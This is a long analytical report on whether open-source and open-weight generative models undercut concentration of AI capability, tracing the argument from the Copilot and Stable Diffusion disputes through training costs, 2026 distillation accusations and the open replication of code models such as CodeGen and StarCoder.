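# Whether open-source generative models weaken concentration of AI capability, and what that means for creator consent

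## The argument and where it came from

A generative model is a program that produces new text, code, pictures or sound after training on a very large number of examples. People made most of those examples, and few of them agreed to this use. Many programmers and artists object that companies have gathered their work in bulk without asking (called data extraction below) and now sell the result back to them. One reply, called the replication argument below, is that no company has a monopoly on the method, because much of the material is public and much of the research is published. On this view, anyone can train a comparable model, so the benefit does not stay with a few firms.

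The argument took shape in 2021 and 2022 around GitHub Copilot, an assistant for programmers, and Stable Diffusion, an image model. The disputes over both products concern how training uses a creator's work and who controls the resulting model.

### How a model learns from examples

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains training with a simple example. A company wants to predict its sales from its advertising budget. It starts with an arbitrary formula, say sales = 2 × advertising + 5,000, compares the predictions with past records, and adjusts the two numbers to reduce the average squared error. After some rounds, the formula might read sales = 50 × advertising + 7,500, with both numbers derived from the records rather than chosen by hand.

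A generative model works on the same principle, with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, in place of two. The weights start out random, so the untrained model produces nonsense. During training, a program gives the model an example, measures how far off its output is, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times.

Text models learn to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. For example, if a passage from Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice* opens "There are few people in England", training makes "people" a little more likely after "There are few", then does the same for every later word in the passage. The passage supplies both the input and the correct answer. For image models such as Stable Diffusion, developers instead add random noise to a captioned picture and train the model to predict the noise, so that subtracting it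 recovers the picture. A model that does this well can start from pure noise and a caption and produce a new image.

People disagree about how much of any one work survives in a model's weights. The U.S. Copyright Office cites the scholars A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, who hold that a learned pattern can be highly abstract, highly specific or anything in between. At the specific end, the pattern is the training example itself, and the model can reproduce it word for word.

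Training happens in stages. Pretraining, the first and most expensive, uses a very large body of data. For leading systems, it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller set of examples and at far lower cost. Different organisations can carry out the two stages. After Meta released the weights of its Llama 3 models, Perplexity and Nvidia trained them further to make their own models.

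Anyone who has a model's weights and a small amount of code can run it. The owner of a proprietary model keeps the weights private and lets others use the model only through a paid or free service. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. The makers of an open-source model, as the Open Source Initiative defines the term, also publish the code and enough information about the training data for someone else to rebuild the model. This report uses "open model" for both kinds where the difference does not matter.

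### Copilot

GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, runs the site where a large share of the world's programmers store and share code. On 29 June 2021 GitHub (2021) announced a limited preview of Copilot, which suggests lines or whole functions as a programmer types. Copilot ran on Codex, an OpenAI model.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, described how OpenAI made Codex. They collected Python files from 54 million public repositories (project folders) on GitHub, filtered them down to 159 gigabytes, and fine-tuned models from OpenAI's GPT family on the result. On a new test of 164 hand-written programming problems, Codex solved 28.8% at the first attempt. GPT-3, the general-purpose model of the time, solved none. The researchers also found, to their surprise, that starting from a pretrained language model gave no better final performance than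 starting fresh, only faster training, possibly because the body of code was so large. So the skill seems to have come mainly from the programmers' code and much less from the general text that came before it. (This was also fine-tuning on an unusually large scale.)

Most publicly shared code carries a licence that sets conditions on its use. Permissive licences ask users to keep the copyright notice. Copyleft licences, such as the well-known GNU General Public License (GPL), also require anyone who distributes a work based on the code to release that work under the same terms. *If Software is My Copilot, Who Programmed My Software?* (Kühn, 2022) set out the case against GitHub for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that defends such licences. By GitHub's own account, the text of the GPL came up more than 700,000 times during training. Nat Friedman, GitHub's chief executive when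 Copilot launched, had said that training on public data is fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission, and that Copilot's output belongs to the user. The Conservancy asked for legal references to support this, and asked why, if there was nothing to worry about, Microsoft had not trained Copilot on the code of Office. It received neither the references nor an explanation.

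The Free Software Foundation, the oldest organisation in the movement, called Copilot "unacceptable and unjust", as Visual Studio Magazine's *FSF Calls for Papers on 'Unacceptable and Unjust' GitHub Copilot* (2021) reported. It then offered to pay for white papers on the question, in a call that Robertson (2021) posted on 28 July 2021. In the call, which Slashdot reprinted, the Foundation wrote that even if everything turned out to be legal, activists wondered whether there was something "fundamentally unfair about a proprietary software company building a service off their work". The complaint is partly that someone built a service out of other people's work and partly that a proprietary company did so. The replication argument addresses the second part.

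Kühn had already imagined a world in which the second part would not arise. In this "software freedom utopia", every programmer can access a global archive of models, rebuild them from scratch and train them further, provided they return the new versions to the archive. The training data, the models and the code they produce all carry copyleft licences. Kühn offered this as a thought experiment to show that machine-written code need not destroy software freedom, and thought Copilot fell far short of it. Developers would also have to do much more than release downloadable weights.

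### Pei's question

On 21 June 2022, GitHub (2022) began selling Copilot for $10 a month or $100 a year, with free access for verified students and maintainers of popular open-source projects. That evening, Marc Sunet (2022) shared the news with libreplanet-discuss, a mailing list for free-software supporters, in *The beast is live*, written as a mock letter from Microsoft. The letter thanked readers for having "unwillingly contributed" and told them they would receive $0.

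Yuchen Pei (2022) responded by asking whether only GitHub could offer something like Copilot. If most of the training data came from public repositories, then perhaps "the only thing stopping people from making something similar" was the computing power needed to turn data into weights.

This is an early form of the replication argument's first step, and other members of the list began adding to it at once. A member writing as Shironeko added a second obstacle, a billion-dollar team of lawyers. Sunet added a third, that GitHub's terms of service might forbid outsiders to copy the site in bulk but allow its owner to, in which case outsiders could read the data but not train on it. Sunet also said that, whatever the law, it was bad behaviour to take other people's work and resell it by subscription. Microsoft had bought a platform that programmers already trusted and had used it for its own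 profit.

Pei's next message explained that the question was about feasibility and was not a defence of Microsoft. Pei wanted to know whether free-software bodies such as Framasoft or Software Heritage could train a "free copilot" on code under GPL-compatible licences and release it under the same kind of licence. On the charge of reselling, Pei argued that open-source supporters care more about what authors get in return, while free-software supporters don't object to someone selling other people's work as long as it stays free. Sunet replied that Copilot failed even that test, because it ran only as a service on someone else's computers and collected code from users' editors. Pei answered that a free version could leave those features out.

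Others were less hopeful about the starting conditions. *GitHub Copilot and open source laundering* (2022), a post by the founder of a GitHub competitor, appeared two days after Copilot went on sale. The founder wrote that machine learning depends on good data and a great deal of computing power, and that nearly everyone in the field keeps both "under lock and key". The post also included an example of Copilot writing out a well-known GPL function verbatim with the wrong licence. The founder asked GitHub to let programmers opt out of training or, better, to train only on code from those who opted in, and to consider paying them a share of the fees.

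### Stable Diffusion and O'Brien's essay

Two months later, the image model Stable Diffusion changed the terms of the discussion because its makers gave the weights away. Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich led the work, with the start-up Stability AI and several volunteer groups. In its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, Stability AI reported that it had trained the model for a month on its cluster of 4,000 data-centre chips. The finished model needed only a single consumer graphics card to run. The company spoke of "democratizing image generation", and its *Stable Diffusion Public Release* of August 2022 let anyone download the weights and use them commercially, subject to some rules of conduct.

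Stable Diffusion's training pictures came from LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion images and captions scraped from the web. The programmer Simon Willison wrote *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022) in the model's first week, delighted that the makers had "released the whole thing". The weights came to about 4.2 gigabytes and the filtered set of pictures to perhaps 600 million, so each artist's contribution to the file was tiny, at around seven bytes per picture. Willison was still troubled that the people who made the images "did not give their consent" and that the model could threaten their livelihoods. Willison compared deciding whether to use it to deciding whether to eat meat, and promised to promote any "vegan" model trained only on out-of-copyright work.

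Danny O'Brien's *On Stable Diffusion* (December 2022) gave the fullest early statement of the replication argument. O'Brien, a writer on digital rights, was answering a friend who had complained on Facebook that a fashionable photo app was built on "work stolen from artists without payment". O'Brien understood the fear that corporations were using large models to resell the web to the people who made it, but thought Stable Diffusion was a poor example because anyone could download, inspect, run and share it.

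O'Brien conceded that building such a model cost around $600,000, so for the moment there was a "power differential" between large corporations, which could afford to experiment, and everyone else. O'Brien expected the gap to close because the know-how came from open science, groups such as EleutherAI (a volunteer research collective) were already training models in public, and the cost would fall, as such costs do. O'Brien accepted that it would be a real grievance if Google built tools that only Google could use to make money from a shared heritage, but argued that the remedy was to make such tools "free, and open, and usable by everyone", not to make them illegal. O'Brien did want artists to be paid. Copyright had once paid them by taking a cut from the costly business of making copies, but O'Brien considered it very poorly suited to a world where copying costs almost nothing.

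The essay contains a second defence that does not depend on who can train which models. O'Brien wrote that a 4.2-gigabyte file cannot be a "heist" of every artwork on the internet, and that it is a summary of what people know about art. Someone who accepts this will see little unfairness in either an open or a proprietary model, while the replication argument is meant for people who do see some.

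### The argument in four steps

Neither Pei nor O'Brien laid the reasoning out formally. Put in order, it runs:

1. Anyone can train a comparable model.
2. So a few companies do not hold the capability, or the gains from it, to themselves.
3. The unfairness of data extraction lies in that concentration.
4. So the unfairness lapses, or shrinks.

Pei raised step 1 as a question. O'Brien offered it as a forecast and came close to step 3 by attributing the grievance to tools that only one company can use.

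Steps 1 and 2 are factual claims, so evidence about costs, access to data, model performance and market shares bears on them, and they could be true in one year and false in another. Step 2 does not follow from step 1 alone, because people who could train a rival model may not do it, and a capability can spread widely while the income from it does not. Step 2 can also be argued from the release of weights, which lets people use a model without training one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* contains a current version of that claim, that open-weight models "distribute power", though its concern is safety and not what creators are owed.

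Step 3 is the moral premise, so counting chips or downloads cannot establish it. It needs an account of what makes taking someone's work unfair, and Sunet's complaint about abused trust suggests a different account.

How much follows in step 4 depends on how much step 3 claims. If concentration was the only source of unfairness and it has gone, the strong conclusion follows: creators have nothing left to complain of, and their consent (informed and voluntary permission for this particular use) is not needed. If concentration has merely eased, even someone who blames it for all the unfairness can conclude only that the unfairness has shrunk. A weaker conclusion follows if concentration was one wrong among several. Its disappearance then removes one complaint but leaves others, such as not having been asked, or losing work to a machine trained on one's own pictures.

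Much also depends on the wording of step 1. "Train" might mean pretraining from scratch or fine-tuning weights that another company chose to release. It might also mean distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one that must already exist. The meaning of "comparable" has changed too. O'Brien's $600,000 paid for a leading image model in 2022, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of building a leading general-purpose system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

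## What it takes to train a comparable model

Limited computing power is a large part of what keeps outsiders from building their own Copilot, but how large depends on what they want to do. Much of the evidence people offer for "anyone can train a comparable model" is about people who downloaded a finished one.

### Running, fine-tuning, rebuilding and training

Running or fine-tuning a model starts from weights that another organisation has paid for, so doing either is weak evidence that anyone else could have produced those weights. Rebuilding a model means repeating the original training from published data and instructions and getting a model that behaves about the same way. Training a new model also requires choosing the data and the design, which leaves room to improve on existing models.

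The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, along with a paper on its method, but did not release the training data. People with enough hardware can run R1 or fine-tune it, but they cannot rebuild it because the paper does not list the training documents or their proportions. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released Olmo 3 with its training data, code and intermediate versions saved during training. A group with enough chips could repeat the whole process, or change one part and see what happens. Apertus, a Swiss model that a public consortium trained on public supercomputers, offers much the same.

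| Release | Run | Fine-tune | Rebuild | Train a new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary model | Through the owner's service | Only if the owner offers it | No | Little help |
| Weights only (DeepSeek-R1) | Yes | Yes | No | Some help from the paper |
| Fully documented (Olmo 3, Apertus) | Yes | Yes | Yes, with enough chips | Data, code and know-how, but no chips |

The best-known releases fall in the middle row. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative asks for. That requirement comes from the Initiative's definition of open-source AI, although the ten criteria Mozilla prints beside the result come from its older definition of open-source software, which does not mention training data. The audit did not cover every open model, and Mozilla credits the Swiss consortium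 with publishing weights, data and training code, so full release is possible but unusual.

A generous licence gives people legal permission to use and change a model's weights, but it does not provide the information needed to reproduce them. In *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, the Open Source Initiative notes that half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report carry a licence it has approved, and that this does not make them open-source AI.

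Even running the best open models takes several servers' worth of chips. According to Mozilla, the best model that fits on one server scores ten points below the top score on a widely used index of model performance, and the best that fits on a single chip scores twenty-three points below it.

### Three meanings of "comparable"

A group that claims to have matched a proprietary model might mean that it followed the same recipe and got the same result, which is what scientists usually mean by replication. Outsiders can do this with Olmo 3 but not with Claude or GPT, because Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the data or the code. In this sense, step 1 of the replication argument holds only for models that are already open, which are not the ones programmers complained about.

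More often the group means that its model reached the same score on some test by a given date. When the new model is released openly, this is called open replication below. The date matters because proprietary models keep improving. Open-weight models have trailed the best of them by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The choice of test matters at least as much. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, can look level with a proprietary model or clearly behind one, depending on the test and the rival. It scored 88.3 on a test of command-line work where the proprietary model Sol scored 88.8, in figures that Mozilla collected mostly from vendors. On professional knowledge work graded by experts, Anthropic's Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points, which under the usual Elo formula means graders would prefer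 Fable's work about 63% of the time.

A third meaning of "comparable" is that users accept the model as a substitute, whatever its scores. In Mozilla's 2026 survey of developers, 79% used open models and 71% used proprietary ones, and only 17% named poor performance as a main difficulty with open models. But half of the developers used both kinds, so for them the open model supplemented the proprietary one. Open models reached production (use in a finished product) 12 percentage points less often, which Mozilla attributes to missing tools rather than weaker models. A programmer who wants an alternative to Copilot needs a working product as well as the weights.

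The replication argument depends on either the second or the third meaning. A model can satisfy one without the other, since it might score below its competitors on every benchmark and still be good enough for most people, or score highest on several and be too awkward to deploy.

### Data, code and staff

Raw text is the easiest ingredient to find. Large web collections are public, and Ai2 has published the text it used, though a developer who used only work whose creators had consented would have much less to draw on. Data for the later stages of training is scarcer. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that a fine-tuning set for a modern model contains around a million prompts with high-quality answers. The prompts are often the hardest part to get, especially those that come with a purpose-built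 environment where the model can later practise the task.

Know-how has spread quickly, much as O'Brien expected. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes two cases. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, with limited public information. OpenAI's release of o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, showed other laboratories that this could be done, and several followed within months, some with several times less computing power.

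The people who can use this knowledge are expensive to hire. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Ten researchers at the OpenAI and Anthropic rate would cost about $3.5 million a year, excluding computing costs.

### The cost of computing

Developers usually estimate the computation in a training run with a simple rule:

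operations ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per weight for each training token. Predicting the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the weight afterwards takes roughly four more.

The smallest model in Meta's first Llama family, released in 2023, had about 7 billion weights and was trained on about 1 trillion tokens. At roughly 6 operations per weight per token, training a model of that size takes 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 4.2 × 10²² operations. A modern data-centre chip (a GPU) might sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, so one chip would need 1.05 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 29,000 hours. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, the run would cost roughly $58,000. A thousand chips would finish it in a little over a day.

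The cost estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume rents of $1.50 to $3.00 and pretraining at 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed. Under those assumptions, the same run costs between about $51,000 and $236,000. A university department or a medium-sized charity could afford either amount.

The newest figure for a leading system in late 2026 comes from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, who said on 4 December that most of the Claude models released this year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The strongest models may have used more. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) assumed 3 × 10²⁶ operations for Fable 5, which would cost about $417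 million at the same rates. The largest training run Epoch AI has estimated is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

| Training run | Operations | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights, 1 trillion tokens | 4.2 × 10²² | 29,000 | $58,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Epoch AI's estimate) | 4 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 million | $5.6 million |
| Ceiling for most Claude models of 2026 | 10²⁶ | 69 million | $139 million |
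| Grok 4 (Epoch AI's estimate) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 347 million | $694 million |

Ritchie (2026) points out in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that outsiders' estimates of this kind can be wrong by as much as a factor of 30, and that half of the models have no estimate. The formula also underestimates the cost of training recent models. Developers now use a good deal of computing for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Chips run much less efficiently at this stage, so each operation costs more.

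O'Brien expected training to get cheaper, and it has for a given level of ability. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms and not just to more computing, which means that matching a 2023 model gets easier every year. But matching the current leader gets harder. According to Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive training run now costs roughly ten times what GPT-4 cost in 2023.

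The table also leaves out most of what developers spend. Before a final run, they test ideas at smaller scales, generate synthetic data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu found that final runs made up 9.6% of spending on research computing at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Z.ai and MiniMax are smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public.

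A follower should be able to skip many of these experiments by learning from the leader's results. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea and Z.ai's does not, but three companies are too few to settle it. Both followers still spent far less than OpenAI in total. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing over a year and Z.ai $216 million, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024. Even MiniMax's budget is far more than Framasoft or Software Heritage, the kind of group Pei had in mind, could afford. The leaders' spending also keeps growing. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, though this includes the cost of serving customers.

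Almost anyone can train a small model like those of 2023, but at most a few dozen companies and governments can train one near the current frontier.

### How distillation works

Distillation lets a developer avoid part of this bill by learning from a model that someone else has already trained. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls it a widely used and legitimate method, which leading companies regularly apply to make small, cheap versions of their own models. In outline, it goes like this:

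1. The developer collects prompts that cover the skills the new model (the student) should learn.
2. The stronger model (the teacher) answers them, ideally with its working.
3. The developer throws out wrong or badly written answers.
4. The student trains on what remains, learning to predict the teacher's answers token by token, just as it learned from human text.
5. The developer usually continues with reinforcement learning, so that the student improves through its own attempts.

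"Distillation" once had a narrower meaning. In a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, a student model learned to match all of a teacher model's probabilities. If the teacher gave "people" a 60% chance of coming next and "men" 20%, the student would learn both numbers. A commercial service normally returns only the chosen words, so Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes today's practice as training on synthetic data.

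In the best public example, DeepSeek's researchers trained several models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on answers from an open teacher, R1. Epoch AI reports that a student with 32 billion weights scored 94.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems, close to R1's 97.3%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 62.1% against R1's 71.5%. A small student can pick up a narrow skill much more easily than broad knowledge. The smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 83.9% on MATH but only 33.8% on GPQA.

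Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1 in this way. By the rule above, training the 32-billion-weight student on them once takes 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations and costs a little over $1,000. That excludes the cost of generating the answers and the much higher costs of training R1 and Qwen.

### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms, to improve their own models. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. In June, Anthropic made a further accusation, against operators affiliated with Alibaba. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), by the American think tank SCSP, lists Anthropic's own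 counts of the exchanges: over 28.8 million for Alibaba, 13 million for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek.

Google documented similar activity without naming anyone, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

The American government went further than the companies. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese firms and called distillation the "critical core" of their development. The agencies also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it left out the true cost of data acquired through distillation. The figure is close to the formula's estimate for the computing in R1's training, so it looks accurate for computing alone.

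Parts of the advisory are hard to accept as written. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but they came out months after the original versions of R1 and V3, which DeepSeek later updated. The advisory also says Moonshot drew significantly on Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks Fable probably had no effect on K3, given the timing.

### How much open models owe to their teachers

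The number of exchanges does not show how much the student gained. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) observed that the disclosures do not measure distillation's overall role, and SCSP concedes that benchmark scores cannot separate distillation's effect from engineering progress. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for deciding whether a student learned from a particular teacher, using the student's weights and ordinary access to the teacher. It beat the strongest earlier methods by 20% for text-to-image models and by more for image classifiers, but it does not measure how good the student would have been without distillation.

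An Epoch AI essay makes the most careful attempt to estimate how far distillation could close the gap between a leading company and one with a tenth of its computing power. The R1 experiment suggests compute savings of several times on GPQA and a hundred times or more on MATH, but these are single tests. As evidence on broader ability, the essay cites Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of Olmo's pipeline, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models also suggest a saving, since they probably have several times fewer weights than the models that taught them. The author's "weak" guess is that distillation narrows a tenfold gap several times without closing it.

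The amount of data companies could have collected from Claude also varies widely. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens from its 13 million exchanges, or about 7,700 tokens each. At the same average length, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would yield about 1.2 billion tokens, roughly a hundredth as much. If Anthropic's counts are even roughly complete for its own service, Claude cannot have contributed much to DeepSeek's progress, though other models may have.

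Lambert expects distillation to matter less over time. It is most useful for introducing a skill the student model lacks, and the model then needs a great deal of reinforcement learning to become competitive. As that later stage has grown, copying answers has contributed a smaller share of performance. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) agrees that distillation is far from the main driver of Chinese progress and argues that losing access to American models would not slow Chinese companies much. CNAS disagrees and argues that developers make faster and larger gains with distillation than they could on their own.

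These positions are closer than they sound, because a teacher model can make gains faster and larger even if developers could still make slower progress without one. Nobody has measured how much slower that progress would be.

Distilled models may only look comparable to the originals. Epoch AI warns that they may do well on popular tests and worse elsewhere, and a White House memorandum of April 2026 held that they match the original on "select benchmarks" but not in full. Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that the memorandum's claim had been true a few months earlier but no longer consistently held, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.1.

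### Whether a taught model supports the premise

If an open model could not have reached its level without a proprietary teacher, people could still download it, so it would support step 2, the claim that a few companies do not keep the capability to themselves. It would do much less to support step 1, because its developer could train a comparable model only because another company had already trained one and sold access to it. That company could stop selling access, or keep its strongest models for selected customers, and followers would have nothing current to learn from. The premise would weaken to something like the claim that well-funded laboratories can follow the leader while the leader lets them or fails to stop them.

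If the teacher model only saved time, the premise holds up better. The developer would have built a comparable model without it, but later and at greater expense, so the ability to train would be its own. Lambert's account supports this reading for the strongest Chinese models. So does Epoch AI's guess, since a company that cuts its computing costs several-fold must still pay for the rest.

The teacher model can also be open. Thinking Machines, an American company, pretrained its model Inkling independently and then used answers from Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. This dependence is much less fragile than dependence on a proprietary model, because no owner can withdraw weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. However, if Kimi was trained on outputs from Claude or GPT, as the American companies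 behind those models allege, Inkling still depends indirectly on a proprietary model.

Distillation changes little about where a model's skill came from. The teacher model learned from creators' work, and so did the student in its own pretraining. Many people have noticed that companies that trained on unlicensed work now object when rivals train on their models' answers. To address this inconsistency, the technology analyst Ben Thompson proposed an American law that would declare collecting training data fair use and bar terms of service that forbid distillation, at least for American companies (cited in Willison, 2026). Any American developer could then learn from the best models on the market, which would make Step 1 easier to defend. The law would also establish that developers had not needed permission from programmers and artists to train on their work.

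## How closely open code models have matched proprietary ones

Open replication of proprietary models is best documented for code, because OpenAI published a test with its first code model in 2021. For the next three years, almost everyone who trained a rival model reported a score on that test.

### HumanEval

The benchmark is HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems on which Codex scored 28.8%. Each problem has the first line of a function, a description of what the function should do, and automatic tests, 7.7 on average. An answer counts as correct only if it passes all of them. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems themselves because Codex had been trained on a large part of GitHub, where programmers had already posted solutions to many published exercises.

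One problem asks for a function that adds up the odd numbers in the even positions of a list. For the list [5, 8, 7, 1] the answer is 12, because Python counts positions from zero, which puts 5 and 7 in positions 0 and 2. A correct solution needs one line:

`return sum(x for x in lst[::2] if x % 2 == 1)`

Codex solved this problem in 17% of its attempts. It solved an easier one, adding 1 to every number in a list, 90% of the time. On a harder one, unscrambling text whose letters had been rearranged within groups of three, it succeeded once in 200 attempts.

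The usual score, pass@1, is the average of these success rates. The researchers draw 200 answers to each problem and divide the number that pass every test by 200, so if 34 pass, the problem scores 0.17. The average is 35.8% over the three problems above and 28.8% over all 164. Codex solved some problems nearly every time and others almost never, so 28.8% doesn't mean that it could solve 47 of the problems and not the rest.

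A more general score, pass@k, gives the model k attempts and asks whether at least one succeeds:

pass@k = average over problems of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k answers out of n, so the fraction is the chance that every answer picked is wrong. For k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n. For two attempts at the problem with 34 correct answers, it gives 1 − (166 × 165) / (200 × 199), or about 31%. With 100 attempts per problem, Codex reached about 70%.

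Open models started far behind proprietary ones. GPT-J, a general text model from EleutherAI with 6 billion parameters, scored 11.4%, slightly below a version of Codex one-twentieth its size.

### The first attempts, in 2022

Four researchers at Carnegie Mellon University made one of the first serious attempts with PolyCoder, which they trained from scratch on public GitHub code in 12 languages (Xu, Alon and colleagues, 2022, *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code*). Training took about six weeks on one machine with eight graphics cards, or roughly 8,000 GPU-hours. PolyCoder had 2.7 billion weights and scored 5.6% on HumanEval, a fifth of Codex's score and slightly below an open general-purpose model of the same size.

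Much of PolyCoder's shortfall came from a lack of resources. The default training schedule called for 320,000 steps, but the team had the budget for only 150,000, and the model was still improving when training stopped. It had been trained on 2.5 billion tokens of Python, against Codex's 100 billion tokens of code. By the usual estimate, training PolyCoder took about an eleventh of the computation that OpenAI used to fine-tune Codex, not counting the training of the general model that Codex started from.

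PolyCoder beat Codex in one language, C, on perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. On C files that PolyCoder had not seen in training, it scored 2.33 and Codex scored 2.55. On Python, the language HumanEval tests, PolyCoder scored 3.18 and Codex 1.47. Codex may have trained on some of the test files, which would have lowered its perplexity and would make PolyCoder's lead in C more impressive.

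A month later, a large company did match the published Codex. Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeGen*, presented a family of models that Salesforce, the business software company, had trained on Google's specialised chips. The largest had 16.1 billion weights. Salesforce started it from random numbers and trained it in three stages, which show where the skill came from:

| Stage | Training data | HumanEval pass@1 |
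|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-NL | The Pile, a public collection of mostly English text with some code | 14.2% |
| CodeGen-Multi | Public code in six languages | 18.3% |
| CodeGen-Mono | 217 gigabytes of Python from GitHub | 29.3% |

The final score was 0.5 points higher than Codex's, a difference of less than one problem in 164, and came eight months after OpenAI's paper. By the time Pei asked in June 2022 whether only GitHub could offer something like Copilot, another company had trained a comparable model and released its weights for free.

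CodeGen matched the Codex of the 2021 paper, but the table with its score also lists newer OpenAI code models at 33.5%, 39.0% and 47.0%. Training on Salesforce's Python collection had added 11 of CodeGen's 29 points. Salesforce kept that collection private, so outsiders could run and fine-tune CodeGen but couldn't rebuild it.

### How BigCode built The Stack

A project called BigCode set out to fix the problem of private data. Two companies ran it, the software firm ServiceNow and Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and more than 600 people from universities and industry joined. In November 2022, Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022), in *The Stack*, released a public dataset of code and explained how they had made it:

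1. They took a public log of activity on GitHub from January 2015 to March 2022 and extracted the names of 220.9 million repositories.
2. A cluster of computers spent a couple of months copying them. It managed 137.4 million, since owners had deleted some of the others or made them private.
3. The repositories held 51.8 billion files, but only about one in ten was unique. The team stored one copy of each, 92 terabytes in all.
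4. They looked for a licence in each repository. GitHub's log gave one for 26.4 million, and the team ran a licence-detection program on the rest.
5. They kept only code under permissive licences. For the 30 languages in the first release, this cut 29.6 terabytes to 3.1.
6. They also made a version without near-duplicates, treating two files as duplicates if they shared more than 85% of their distinct words and symbols. This removed over half of what remained and left about 1.5 terabytes.

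The team left out copyleft code such as GPL programs because that community had objected most strongly to this kind of training. Far more code was excluded because it had no licence at all, as was the case for 82% of repositories. Developers could check whether the dataset included their code and ask for its removal.

The licence filter could miss GPL files that someone had wrongly copied into a permissive project, because the team kept any file that appeared in at least one permissively licensed repository. The first version also mistakenly included some code under weaker copyleft licences, which the team later removed.

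The researchers trained small models, with 350 million weights, on different versions of the Python data. Models trained only on permissively licensed code could match the published scores of Codex and CodeGen models of that size, while models trained on code under every licence beat those scores by a large margin. A developer who ignores licences therefore gets a better model from the same amount of computing, at least at this small scale.

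*From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field, calls The Stack family the most influential resource for pretraining code models. The second version has about 900 billion tokens in more than 600 languages.

### StarCoder and the first Copilot

BigCode's main model, StarCoder, was a test of whether permissively licensed data could produce a full-sized rival to Copilot. In *StarCoder*, Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2023) reported training a model with 15.5 billion weights from scratch on 1 trillion tokens, mostly from The Stack, and then on another 35 billion tokens of Python. Hugging Face supplied the computing. The main run used 512 data-centre chips for just under four weeks, or 320,256 GPU-hours, 40 times as many as the Carnegie Mellon team used. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $640,000, close to the figure O'Brien quoted for Stable Diffusion.

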